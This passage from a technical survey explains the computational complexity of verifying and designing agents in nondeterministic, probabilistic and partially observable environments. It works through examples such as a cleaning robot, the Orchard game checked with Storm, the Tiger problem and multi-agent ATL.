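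The worn motor changes the results of checking more than the amount of work involved. The claim that the clockwise agent never leaves the grid is still true. But the claim that it always cleans the floor is now false, because in one of its runs the suction fails at every attempt. A nondeterministic model doesn't specify how likely that run is, so the checker can't exclude it as improbable.

Engineers can exclude such a run in several ways. They can make a fairness assumption, under which anything that could happen at every attempt eventually does. They can assume that the suction never fails more than, say, twice in a row, and add a small counter to the state. Or they can measure how often it fails. If each attempt works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, three attempts remove the dirt with probability 0.999, and the cleaner eventually succeeds with probability 1.

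### Finding an agent that succeeds on every branch

Branching makes it harder to find a suitable agent as well as to check one. Wooldridge (2000), in *The computational complexity of agent design problems*, asked how hard it is to determine whether any agent can be sure of completing a task in a given environment. For runs of limited length, he found this problem PSPACE-complete for both achievement and maintenance tasks. Wooldridge and Dunne then worked out how the answer depends on the environment:

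| Environment | Deterministic | Nondeterministic |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent, no limit on run length | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| History-dependent, limited run length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| History-independent, limited run length | NL-complete | P-complete |

If run length is unlimited, the problem is undecidable even in a deterministic environment. Stewart suggests using the halting problem to prove this for maintenance tasks. The environment can run a computer program alongside the agent and enter a bad state if the program ever halts.

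Even so, a checker can sometimes get an answer if it runs for long enough. For an achievement task, it can test whether some agent is sure to succeed within one action, then within two, and so on. If each action has finitely many possible results and a suitable agent exists, the checker will eventually confirm this, because some fixed number of actions is enough for every run of that agent to reach the goal. If no suitable agent exists, the checker may run forever. For a maintenance task, the checker can eventually confirm that every agent will fail, when that is true, but no procedure can confirm in every case that some agent will avoid failure forever.

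A limit on run length makes the problem decidable. In a deterministic environment, a successful agent needs only a list of actions, since it knows in advance what each one will do. The list is short and easy to check, so the problem is in NP. In a nondeterministic environment, the best action may depend on what has happened so far. The agent then needs a plan that covers every branch, which can be exponentially long.

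If the environment is also history-independent, the checker can work with a graph of states. In a deterministic environment, it only has to find out whether a path leads to the goal. This problem is complete for NL, a class of problems in P that need very little memory if the algorithm may guess. In a nondeterministic environment, the checker can work backwards from the set of goal states, $W_0$:

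$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \{\, s : \text{some action in } s \text{ has results, all of them in } W_k \,\}$$

The set $W_k$ contains exactly the states from which an agent can guarantee reaching the goal within $k$ actions. A shield uses the opposite calculation, which collects the states from which every action might lead to an unsafe state. With $N$ states, $W_k$ stops growing after at most $N$ rounds.

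History dependence therefore adds more to the computation required than nondeterminism does. Both problems have polynomial-time algorithms when there is no history dependence, but when there is, nobody has found one for either problem or proved that none exists. A modeller can always remove history dependence by adding the relevant history to the state, but the number of states may then grow exponentially.

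### Three states and two actions

Stewart asked whether the design problem becomes easier when the environment has very few states and actions. He kept the limit on run length and allowed history dependence, and got the same answers for achievement and maintenance tasks:

| | One action | Two or more actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two states | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Three or more states | co-NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |

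The problem is trivial when the environment has one state, but three states and two actions already make it as hard as it is with any larger number.

The problem is difficult even with only three states because the environment's response can depend on the whole run so far, not just the current state. If each round offers two actions and two possible results, there are about a trillion different histories after 20 rounds.

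Stewart's proof uses alternating Turing machines, which are theoretical computers whose steps can have several possible continuations. For the machine to accept an input, at least one continuation must succeed at some steps, and all of them must succeed at the others. Such machines can solve every problem in PSPACE in polynomial time.

Stewart turned each of these machines into an environment with three states. The agent's two actions, "left" and "right", pick the continuation at steps where one success is enough, and the environment's responses pick it at steps where every continuation has to succeed. Two of the states record whether the computation went left or right, and the third is the goal, reached when the machine accepts. After each action, the environment replays the computation from the history to determine what can happen next. Some agent reaches the goal on every run exactly when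 the machine accepts its input. An algorithm that decides whether such an agent exists for these three-state environments could therefore solve every problem in PSPACE.

The problem is no harder than that, because a search can explore the tree one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory.

In an achievement task with only two states, one state is the goal and the other is not. If an action may lead to either, the run that reaches the goal has succeeded, so the agent never has more than one unfinished run to plan for. A list of actions is therefore again enough, even though the environment branches.

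With only one action, only one agent is possible, so the design problem becomes the problem of verifying that agent. The environment can still branch, and a single run that misses the goal proves that the agent fails, which is why the problem is co-NP-complete. With two states and one action, neither the agent nor the environment has a choice that matters, so the checker just follows the one unfinished run.

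The table changes under the optimistic standard, which requires only one successful run. One such run is enough to prove success, so the problem with three states and one action is NP-complete instead of co-NP-complete.

Stewart also classified the problem for maintenance tasks with runs of up to $2^b$ actions, where the original limit was $b$. Each class in the table then becomes its exponential counterpart. Even the case with two states and one action is complete for deterministic exponential time, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas this is only believed of NP-complete problems.

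Stewart concludes that anyone who wants a tractable problem should restrict how the environment responds rather than how many states or actions it has. Requiring the responses to be quick to calculate doesn't help, since his results hold even when the environment's program runs in linear time. The problem does become tractable if the responses don't depend on history.

### Designing an agent and checking one

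Laurence and colleagues studied the same design problem for reactive agents. In a deterministic environment, the problem is NP-complete, as it is for agents with perfect recall. In a nondeterministic environment, it is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, which computer scientists believe to be easier than PSPACE-complete. Problems in $\Sigma_2^p$ have the form "is there an $x$ such that, for every $y$, some easily checked condition holds?" Here, the task is to find an agent $x$ and verify that the condition holds for every run $y$.

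In the proof, the agent and the environment take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. The agent sets $x_1$ to true or false, the environment sets $y_1$, the agent sets $x_2$, and so on. The run reaches the goal if the formula is true under these values. A reactive agent setting $x_2$ sees only that it is time to set $x_2$, so it has to choose all its values in advance.

If the formula is "$x_2$ equals $y_1$", an agent with perfect recall can copy the value the environment chose, while a reactive agent will be wrong on some run. Memory makes more tasks achievable, but it also makes it harder to determine whether a task is achievable, because the agent's later choices can depend on the environment's earlier ones.

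Verifying an existing agent doesn't require searching for one. Stewart reports that the basic verification problem studied by Wooldridge and Dunne is PSPACE-complete, which suggests that checking an agent can be as hard as designing one. But not every task is this hard to check. If runs have a limited length, the agent's program is fast, and the task is only to reach a goal or avoid a bad state, one bad run is enough to show that the agent fails. The problem is therefore in co-NP.

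Verification is PSPACE-complete if judging whether a single finished run succeeded is already PSPACE-complete. Judging all the runs takes little more memory than judging one, because the checker can go through them one at a time. The difficulty of verification therefore depends on the specification as well as on the branching.

Jamroga warns in *Easy Yet Hard* that researchers can get different complexity results for the same problem by changing its setting, and that these results are often far from how hard the problem is to solve in practice. For example, Wooldridge and Dunne's history-independent results measure complexity by the number of individually listed states. The problem may no longer look easy when engineers describe the same environment as a set of concurrent programs, as Lomuscio and Raimondi found for model checking.

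### Markov decision processes

So far, every possible result has counted equally, however likely it is. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds the probability of each result. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability $P(s, a, s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For each action available in a state, the probabilities of the next states add up to 1.

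Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, describe a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, it can try to go east or southeast. Going east works with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The Markov decision process (MDP) that models the robot specifies what may happen after each action, but not which action the robot will choose.

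If the robot's policy is known, a checker can add it to the model. The result is a Markov chain, in which every step has a definite probability, so the robot has a single probability of entering the hazardous square. If the policy is unknown, the checker can only give a range of probabilities. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verification as showing that a bound holds for every policy. To show that the robot's probability of entering the hazardous square is at most 1% under every policy, the checker calculates the highest probability that any policy could produce. To show that the robot's probability of reaching the goal is at least 80% under every policy, it calculates the lowest.

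There are infinitely many policies, since a policy may depend on the whole history and may choose at random. But when the question is only whether the agent ever reaches certain states, policies that always take the same action in the same state achieve both the highest and lowest probabilities. An MDP has finitely many of these policies. With a deadline, the best action also depends on how much time is left, so the policy needs some memory.

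### A game small enough to solve by hand

The tutorial on the model checker Storm by Volk and colleagues includes a version of the children's game Orchard that is small enough to check by hand. The player wins by picking two apples and two cherries before the raven, which starts two steps away, reaches the orchard. Each round, the die shows an apple, a cherry, a basket or the raven, with probability 1/4 each. For an apple or a cherry, the player picks one fruit of that kind, if any are left. For the basket, the player can pick either kind. For the raven, the raven moves one step closer.

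Start near the end, with one apple left and the raven one step away. The player wins at once with an apple or a basket and loses with the raven. A cherry changes nothing, because the cherries are gone. If $v$ is the probability of winning from here, then

$$v = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Earlier positions can be worked out in the same way. Suppose two apples and one cherry are left, the raven is two steps away, and the die shows the basket. If the player picks an apple, one fruit of each kind is left and the probability of winning is 19/24, or about 0.79. If the player picks the cherry, two apples are left and the probability is 20/27, or about 0.74. The player should take the apple, because a later roll is less likely to be wasted when both kinds of fruit are left.

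Working back to the start gives a winning probability of 329/576, or about 0.571, and Storm computes the same value. A player who always makes the worse choice would win with probability 641/1152, or about 0.556. The player's decisions in this small game therefore change the probability of winning by only about 1.5 percentage points.

### Value iteration

Solving equations by hand is impractical for a model with thousands of states. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, probabilistic model checkers most often use value iteration instead. The checker gives each target state the value 1 and every other state the value 0. It then repeatedly updates the states outside the target:

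$$x^{(n+1)}_s = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, x^{(n)}_{s'}$$

For each action, the sum averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The checker keeps the largest result across the actions, or the smallest when computing the lowest probability. After $n$ updates, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching the target within $n$ steps.

With one apple left and the raven one step away, updating once per round gives 0, 0.5, 0.625, 0.656 and 0.664. The values approach 2/3 from below but never reach it, so the checker needs a rule for when to stop.

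The simple rule of stopping when the values hardly change can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose that each second a robot has one chance in ten million of reaching its charger and one chance in ten million of breaking down. It will reach the charger first with probability 1/2. The first update changes the value from 0 to 0.0000001. A checker that stops when the change is less than a millionth would stop there and report that the robot almost never reaches the charger.

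Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that newer variants of value iteration guarantee the accuracy of their results. The direction of an error also matters for safety claims. If the target is a failure, stopping the iteration early underestimates the probability of reaching it, which makes the system look safer than it is.

Volk and colleagues also analysed the full game, which has four kinds of fruit, four pieces of each, a six-sided die and a raven that starts five steps away. Storm calculated that the best policy wins with probability 0.6314, and three methods agreed to within a millionth. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds for the model's 22,469 states. When they relaxed the required precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815. A checker with that setting would wrongly confirm that no policy can win more than 60% of the time.

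Storm can compute many other properties of the same model. The game lasts between 20.9 and 22.3 rounds on average, depending on the players' choices. If the raven gets within one step of the orchard, the best chance of winning falls to 0.32.

### Longer specifications

The effort needed to check an MDP grows only polynomially with its size, but it can grow much faster with the length of the specification. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis studied programs with specifications in the temporal logic LTL. If chance is the only source of branching, the problem is in PSPACE, and their algorithm takes time exponential in the length of the specification. If the program also has nondeterministic choices, the problem is complete for double exponential time, so the required time can grow like $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is the length of the specification.

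Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace the extra computation to an automaton, a machine that the checker builds from the specification to follow a run and track whether it meets the requirement. The checker then adds the automaton's state to the state of the MDP. The automaton has to be deterministic, so its next state can't depend on how the run will continue, and it may need doubly exponentially many states.

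Specifications are usually short, so this may be manageable. A simple question about reaching a goal or avoiding a bad state doesn't require the automaton, and the computation needed grows only linearly with the length of the specification.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The result 0.6314 assumes a perfectly fair die. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of each face, 1/6, with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36. The probabilities still have to add up to 1, but each can be up to 1/36 higher or lower than in a fair die. This is called an interval MDP, and Storm can resolve the uncertainty either in the player's favour or against the player:

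| Assumption about the die | Best probability of winning |
|---|---|
| The most helpful probabilities in the intervals | 0.7961 |
| Exactly 1/6 for each face | 0.6314 |
| The least helpful probabilities in the intervals | 0.4315 |

Shifting the probability of each face by less than three percentage points can lower the winning probability by about 20 percentage points or raise it by about 16. Volk and colleagues remark that this shift affects the winning probability much more than the player's strategy does. The effect is large because the game lasts more than 20 rounds and the same small bias can matter in each one. The claim that the players can win at least half of their games is true for a fair die but unproved for a die whose probabilities are only known to lie within these intervals.

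The intervals probably overstate what a real die could do. In an interval MDP, the probabilities can differ from one state to the next, so the die can roll fewer apples when the player needs apples and fewer cherries when the player needs cherries. A real die has the same bias throughout the game. The true range for a single biased die therefore lies between 0.4315 and 0.7961, and it may be much narrower.

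Storm can also treat a bias as an unknown constant and give the probability of winning as a formula. This keeps the bias the same in every round, but Volk and colleagues found that the formula was already very large for the small game, which has 90 states. They note that Storm can avoid computing the full formula by checking whether a requirement holds for every value in a region of possible values.

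Some conclusions depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely each one is. An unreachable bad state stays unreachable whatever the probabilities of the possible outcomes are. In a finite MDP, the same is true of any claim that something will happen with probability 1. For example, the vacuum cleaner with the worn motor will eventually remove the dirt whether the suction works nine times out of ten or once in a hundred. An engineer who doesn't trust the probabilities can still rely on these conclusions if the model is right about which outcomes are possible, but they don't show how long success will take.

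### Estimating a probability from sample runs

All these calculations need the whole model in some form. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, contrast them with statistical model checking, which estimates the probability by simulating many random runs. It doesn't need to store all the states, so it can handle models far too large to search.

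Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs required. If the runs are independent and each one either fails or doesn't, then

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough for the observed failure rate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, except with probability at most $\delta$. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, which gives 18,445 runs. The number of states does not appear in the formula. The same 18,445 runs would do for the small Orchard game or for a model with $10^{70}$ states, as long as each run ends within a reasonable time.

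Halving the error of a sampled estimate takes four times as many runs, and an error of 0.001 takes more than 1.8 million. Sampling would be a poor choice for the full Orchard game, since Storm calculates the answer to within a millionth in a fraction of a second.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to measurements of the real world. By this formula, 2,391 rolls of a die are enough to estimate the probability of one face to within 1/36 with 95% confidence. With the die's probabilities known only to that precision, the chance of winning Orchard could still be anywhere between 43% and 80%.

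If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about one in a thousand. We can't conclude that it is zero, however many runs we add.

### Choices that have no probabilities

A simulator has to pick an outcome whenever it reaches a choice. If the model gives probabilities, the simulator can use them to pick at random. If an unknown agent, a user or an attacker makes the choice, there are no probabilities to use, and any that the simulator assumes will affect the answer.

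Suppose an agent passes through 20 rooms with two doors each, and one particular sequence of doors leads to a hazard. A simulator that picks doors at random will reach the hazard about once in a million runs. A test of 18,445 runs has a 98% chance of missing it, and its estimate will be within 0.01 of the correct value for an agent that chooses at random. But an agent that always follows the hazardous sequence will reach the hazard every time. The highest probability of reaching the hazard over all policies is therefore 1, which the simulation does not reveal.

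More runs would eventually find this hazard, but the average would still be wrong, because the simulator accurately measures one policy while the claim is about all of them. When the agent is a known program, the simulator can run it and avoid the problem on the agent's side. The problem remains if the environment also contains choices without probabilities, such as what a malicious user will type.

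A program can use simulations to search for a harmful policy instead of choosing at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues list reinforcement learning and Monte Carlo tree search among methods that combine sampling with model checking. If the search finds a policy that fails in 30% of its runs, the highest failure probability across all policies must be about 30% or more. If the search finds no harmful policy, one may still exist. To rule that out, the checker has to calculate an upper bound that covers every choice, which again requires accounting for the whole model.

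### Rare failures

Sampling is also weak when failures are rare, even if every choice has a probability. Suppose a system fails in one run out of a million. An estimate with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish this system from one that never fails, or from one that fails in one run out of a thousand. It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. Estimating the failure probability to within a tenth of its value, with the same confidence, takes about 384 million runs. If each run lasts a second, that is about 12 years on one machine.

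Numerical model checking does not have this difficulty, because it can calculate a probability of one in a billion as easily as one in two, provided that the model fits in memory and the calculation is precise enough. If the model doesn't fit, the checker can explore only the most likely states, then calculate the probability of failing within the explored part and the probability of ever leaving it. If these are 0.00001 and 0.00002, the true probability of failure is between 0.00001 and 0.00003, because at worst every run that leaves the explored part fails.

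Engineers can also steer the simulation towards failures. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Ragtimer, a tool for models of chemical reactions, which uses guided simulations to find part of the state space and then calculates a lower bound on the probability of a rare event. A lower bound can show that a failure is too likely to accept, but showing that it is unlikely enough requires an upper bound, which a few guided runs to failure can't provide.

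## What changes when the agent cannot see the whole state?

When an agent cannot see the whole state, checking a single agent is still a finite task if its memory is finite and the checker can see every state of the model. Questions about every possible agent become much harder, and no algorithm can answer some of them, even if the environment has finitely many states, actions and percepts.

### Observations and beliefs

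A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, every state has one observation, and several states may share it. If two histories contain the same observations and actions, the agent must respond to both in the same way. States that share an observation must also offer the same actions, since otherwise the agent could tell them apart by their available actions.

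When the agent cannot see the whole state, memory matters even for simple tasks. Kwiatkowska and colleagues return to their robot on six squares and make two of the squares look the same to it. A robot that always makes the same move when it sees either of these squares cannot reach the goal without entering the hazardous square. A robot with memory can go east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the right one of the two, and then go south.

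An agent can summarise its whole history in a belief, which gives the probability of each state. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) set out the rule for updating it in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*. If the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$, its new belief in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\sum_{s} b(s)\, T(o, s' \mid s, a)}{\sum_{s''} \sum_{s} b(s)\, T(o, s'' \mid s, a)}$$

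where $T(o, s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ produces observation $o$ and leads to state $s'$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The standard small example is the Tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, and a tiger waits behind one of them. The agent can listen or open a door, and opening a door ends the game. Suppose that listening indicates the correct side 80% of the time. The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that the tiger is on the left. If it hears the tiger on the left, its belief becomes

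$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

Another sound from the left raises the belief to $0.64/0.68$, or about 0.94. A sound from the right would then bring it back to 0.8.

### Why a finite model can have infinitely many beliefs

In this version of the Tiger problem, the agent's belief depends only on the difference between the number of sounds it has heard from the left and from the right. If it has heard $d$ more from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is $4^d/(4^d+1)$. There is no largest $d$, so the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, including 0.8, 0.941, 0.985 and 0.996. Although the tiger has only two possible positions, the belief works like the hidden counter of the two-button machine.

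The usual way to analyse a POMDP is to turn it into a belief MDP, in which each state is a belief. The agent always knows its own belief, so the new model is fully observable. Each action leads to one new belief for each possible observation. A checker can search this model like any other, but in the Tiger problem it keeps reaching new beliefs, so the search never ends.

Some POMDPs have finitely many reachable beliefs. Fijalkow and colleagues give the example of deterministic POMDPs, where the state and action determine both the next state and the observation. The only uncertainty is about the starting state, and observations can only rule out possible starting states. The number of reachable beliefs may be exponential, but it is finite, so the search ends.

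The Tiger problem also has no best policy. By listening longer, an agent can bring its chance of survival arbitrarily close to 1. But after any finite number of sounds, the tiger could still be behind either door, so no agent that opens a door survives with probability 1. In a finite MDP, by contrast, there is always a policy that achieves the highest possible probability of reaching a goal.

### Which questions have an algorithm?

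*Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) and *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) show which questions about POMDPs a computer can settle. EXPTIME is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in exponential time.

| Does some policy … | Any memory | Finite memory |
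|---|---|---|
| reach the goal with probability above 0? | NL-complete | NL-complete |
| reach the goal with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| meet a parity objective with probability 1? | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |
| reach the goal with probability above a threshold, such as 1/2? | Undecidable | Undecidable |

Whether an agent can reach a goal with probability above 0 does not depend on what it can see. The checker draws an arrow from one state to another whenever some action might lead there. If the arrows form a path to the goal, an agent that picks its actions at random will follow that path with some positive probability, even if it sees nothing. If there is no path, no agent can reach the goal. A checker can therefore show that no agent can ever enter a bad state by using the ordinary search over states and ignoring observations.

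To decide whether an agent can reach the goal with probability 1, the checker must track which states are possible after each history, but not how likely each one is. A model with $n$ states has at most $2^n - 1$ sets of possible states, so the search is finite but may be exponentially long.

Replacing beliefs with sets of possible states does not work for every question. Suppose a machine may have a hidden fault. A sound machine runs forever, while a faulty one looks the same until it breaks down. If the checker keeps only the set {sound, faulty}, a breakdown seems possible at every step, so the checker concludes that the machine will eventually break down with probability 1, even though it may be sound and run forever. The 2009 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues uses an example of this form to show why keeping only the set fails when the question is whether an agent has any chance of staying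 safe forever.

A parity objective gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Parity objectives can express every LTL requirement. For example, suppose the Tiger game restarts each time the agent opens a door, whether or not it chose well. We want the agent to keep opening doors but to make only finitely many mistakes. We can give mistakes the number 1, correct choices 2 and listening 3.

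An agent that opens a door whenever the difference between the counts reaches 3 keeps making mistakes forever, in one round out of 65 on average. It could instead wait for a difference of 1 in the first round, 2 in the second, and so on. The probabilities of a mistake are then 1/5, 1/17, 1/65, ..., which add up to less than 0.3. With probability 1, this agent makes only finitely many mistakes. But it needs a counter without an upper limit, and no agent with finite memory can do the same.

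The undecidability proofs for parity objectives rely on agents with infinite memory. In their 2013 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues point out that engineers can only build agents with finite memory, so they restricted the problem to those agents. They proved that if any finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 1, then so does one with at most $2^{3dn}$ memory states, where $d$ is the number of different priorities and $n$ the number of states. This limit makes the problem decidable, but it is large even for small cases. With four states and three priorities, it is about 69 billion memory states.

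Limiting the agent to finite memory does not make the threshold question decidable. If an agent always receives the same observation, its policy is just a list of actions. An idea of Condon and Lipton from 1989 lets us build an environment that treats this list as a record of a program's run. The environment has too little memory to check the record exactly, but it can catch errors with random tests. If the program halts, some list passes with high probability, and if it never halts, every list probably fails. An algorithm for the threshold question would therefore solve the halting problem. Each list is finite, so an agent with finite memory can follow it, but there is no limit on how long the list may have to be.

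Approximating the answer is also undecidable. Fijalkow and colleagues note that no algorithm can always distinguish a POMDP in which the best chance of reaching the goal is above 2/3 from one in which it is below 1/3. A deadline makes the problem decidable, because the agent then has finitely many possible histories. Deciding whether a policy can achieve a given total reward by the deadline is PSPACE-complete.

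What can be approximated also depends on whether the question is about the best agent or the worst. Fijalkow and colleagues report that an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of staying safe forever in any POMDP, so a designer can estimate how well the best agent could avoid a failure. A verifier who wants a guarantee about every agent needs the probability that the worst agent reaches a failure state, which no algorithm can approximate in general.

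### Checking one given agent

Despite these results, a checker can still verify an agent that has already been built. As in an MDP, adding a known policy to the model gives a Markov chain. Each state of the chain combines a state of the environment with the contents of the agent's memory, so $n$ environment states and $m$ possible memory contents give at most $n \times m$ states. The checker can find the probability of reaching any of them by solving linear equations, without calculating beliefs.

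For example, suppose an agent in the original Tiger game listens until it is at least 98% sure where the tiger is, and then opens the other door. It needs to remember only the difference between the two counts, which runs from −3 to 3. The environment has four states (tiger on the left, tiger on the right, survived and eaten), so the chain has at most 7 × 4 = 28 states. The search over all policies for this game never ends, but solving this chain shows that the agent survives with probability 64/65, or about 98.5%, and listens 4.8 times on average.

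The chain can still be far too large if the agent has a lot of memory, as agents built on language models usually do. One remedy is to design the agent with a small memory from the start. PAYNT, one of the tools that Andriushchenko and colleagues describe, searches directly for policies with finite memory.

### Orchard with hidden trees

Volk and colleagues also made a version of Orchard in which the players can't see how much fruit is on each tree, only which kinds they can still pick. The model still has 22,469 states, but the players receive only 546 different observations. Storm calculated a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability of winning, and both were 0.63135, the same value as for players who see everything.

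The players lose nothing by not seeing the whole state, because they know how much fruit there was at the start and see every roll of the die. They can therefore always work out what is left, so each belief they can reach gives probability 1 to a single state.

In another version, someone secretly steals fruit at random before the game starts. The players now have less to pick, so the game is easier, but they can't work out the exact state by counting. Storm gave these results:

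| Version of the game | Players see the full state | Players see only observations |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.63135 | 0.63135 |
| Hidden theft | 0.66574 | 0.65986 |

The players do about 0.6 percentage points worse when they cannot see the trees. This difference is small, but Volk and colleagues report that the calculation took much longer than for the fully observable game.

The two values for the theft version show when a checker can safely ignore the limits on what an agent sees. An agent that sees the full state can also follow any policy that uses only observations, so the fully observable model gives an upper bound on what any agent can achieve. A checker using this model would correctly confirm that no player can win more than 67% of the time. It would fail to confirm the same claim for 66%, although that claim is true of players who cannot see the trees. It would also wrongly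 confirm that some such player can win at least 66% of the time.

### How belief exploration gives two bounds

Since the search over beliefs may never end, a checker explores only some beliefs. At each belief where it stops, it needs an estimate of what the agent could still achieve.

The checker can compute a lower bound from any policy that the agent could follow from a given belief, since the best policy does at least as well. For an upper bound, it can assume that the agent sees the full state from then on. It takes the best probability from each state in the fully observable model and averages these, weighted by the belief. Working backwards from these bounds gives lower and upper bounds for the starting belief.

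In the Tiger game, suppose the checker stops wherever the difference between the counts reaches 3. An agent that opens the door less likely to hide the tiger there survives with probability 64/65 (about 0.985), and an agent that could see the tiger would survive with probability 1, so the best chance of survival lies between these values. If the checker continues until the difference is 5, the lower bound rises to 1024/1025 (about 0.999).

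Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a related method that uses a fixed grid of beliefs. When the agent reaches a belief between the grid points, the checker replaces it with a random choice among nearby points whose average is the true belief. This gives an upper bound, because the agent in the altered model learns which point it is at, and extra information can't make it do worse. If the bounds are too far apart, the checker can repeat the calculation with a finer grid.

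The bounds are correct whenever the checker stops, but running it longer may not make them converge. If they always converged, the checker could approximate the best probability for every POMDP, which is impossible. Fijalkow and colleagues found a class of POMDPs for which their algorithm always brings the bounds as close as the user wants. In these POMDPs, the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, so once an agent knows the state, it will know every later state too. The class includes the version of the Tiger game that ends when a door opens, even though that game has infinitely many beliefs.

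Tools for POMDPs are less mature than those for MDPs. Andriushchenko and colleagues say that tool support for POMDPs and other advanced models is in its infancy. Their 2023 comparison used three test problems for POMDPs and 229 for exploring ordinary state spaces.

### Several agents with different views

When several agents act together, a verifier may want to know what a team of them can bring about. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends CTL with statements of the form $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle \varphi$, which mean that the agents in team $A$ have a joint strategy that makes $\varphi$ true whatever the other agents do.

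*I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) gives the example of two robots that carry an oxygen tank to a patient, Bob. The tank is heavy, so it moves only when both robots go the same way around a circle of three places: the salon, the balcony and Bob's room. One robot can go left or right, but the other can only go left. From the salon, they can get the tank to Bob by moving left twice, so "the two robots can eventually bring the tank to Bob" is true, but "the two robots can bring the tank to Bob in one step" is false.

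If all the agents see the full state, ATL model checking takes polynomial time. The checker works backwards from the goal, as it does for a single agent, and collects the states from which the team can guarantee reaching it. The richer logic ATL\* allows any LTL requirement as the goal. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) lists ATL\* model checking as complete for double exponential time.

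Working backwards goes wrong when agents can't see the full state. Suppose a robot has one chance to open the drawer that contains Bob's medicine, but doesn't know which of two drawers it's in. Each possible state has a correct action, so the checker would mark both states as winning. But the states look the same to the robot, so it has to choose the same drawer in both, and it will be wrong in one of them.

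Whether the robot can get the medicine then depends on what we mean by "can". Under the "objective" reading of ATL, a strategy only has to work from the actual state, so the robot can get the medicine. If it is in the left drawer, for example, the strategy "open the left drawer" works. Under the "subjective" reading, the same strategy has to work from every state the team considers possible, so the robot can't. The subjective reading is more informative for a helpful robot. When the agent is a burglar guessing the code of a safe, the objective reading is more cautious because it counts a lucky guess.

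Under either reading, the checker has to consider whole strategies instead of choosing the best action in each state separately. If the agents have no memory, a strategy is a short table with one action for each observation. Checking whether a given table works takes polynomial time, so deciding whether a good one exists is in NP. Because ATL formulas can nest such questions, the full problem is complete for $\Delta_2^P$, the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can call an NP solver.

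Model checking ATL with imperfect information is undecidable if the agents remember everything they have observed. Researchers had repeated this result for years based on unpublished work by Yannakakis before Dima and Ţiplea (2011) published a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They built a game in which two agents try to avoid an error state while a third decides how the run branches. Some runs represent cells on a Turing machine's tape and others represent the gaps between cells, so all the runs of a given length together describe the tape at one moment.

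To simulate the Turing machine, the game has to pass information between neighbouring cells, although separate runs can't communicate. It does this by limiting what the agents can see. Agent 1 can't distinguish the run for a cell from the run for the gap beside it, so it must act the same way in both. Agent 2 can't distinguish the run for that gap from the run for the next cell, so it must also act the same way in both. Together, these constraints link each cell to the next. The two agents can avoid the error state forever exactly when the Turing machine never halts.

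The construction needs two agents who each see something that the other doesn't. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) showed that the problem becomes decidable for systems with hierarchical observation, where the agents can be ranked so that each sees everything that the agents below it see. As with POMDPs, the difficulty also disappears if the team already exists and its members have finite memories, because the checker can add those memories to the state.

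The $\Delta_2^P$ result assumes that the input lists every state. For models described compactly with Boolean variables, Huang, Chen and Su (2015) classified memoryless ATL as complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that both halves of their proof fail. The proof of NEXP-hardness used a claim about what a team can achieve in one step, but checking such claims is only PSPACE-complete. To show that the problem is in NEXP, the 2015 proof used an algorithm that switches repeatedly between "some choice works" and "every choice works", which an NEXP algorithm can't do.

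The correct class is $P^{NEXP}$, in which a polynomial-time algorithm may call an NEXP solver. One might expect this from the result for listed states, which has NP in place of NEXP. He and colleagues also found that ATL\* falls into the same class for compact models, although it is PSPACE-complete when the input lists every state. These are worst-case results, and people do use such logics on real systems, with Galimullin and colleagues citing work on electronic voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts.

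### What the verifier can see

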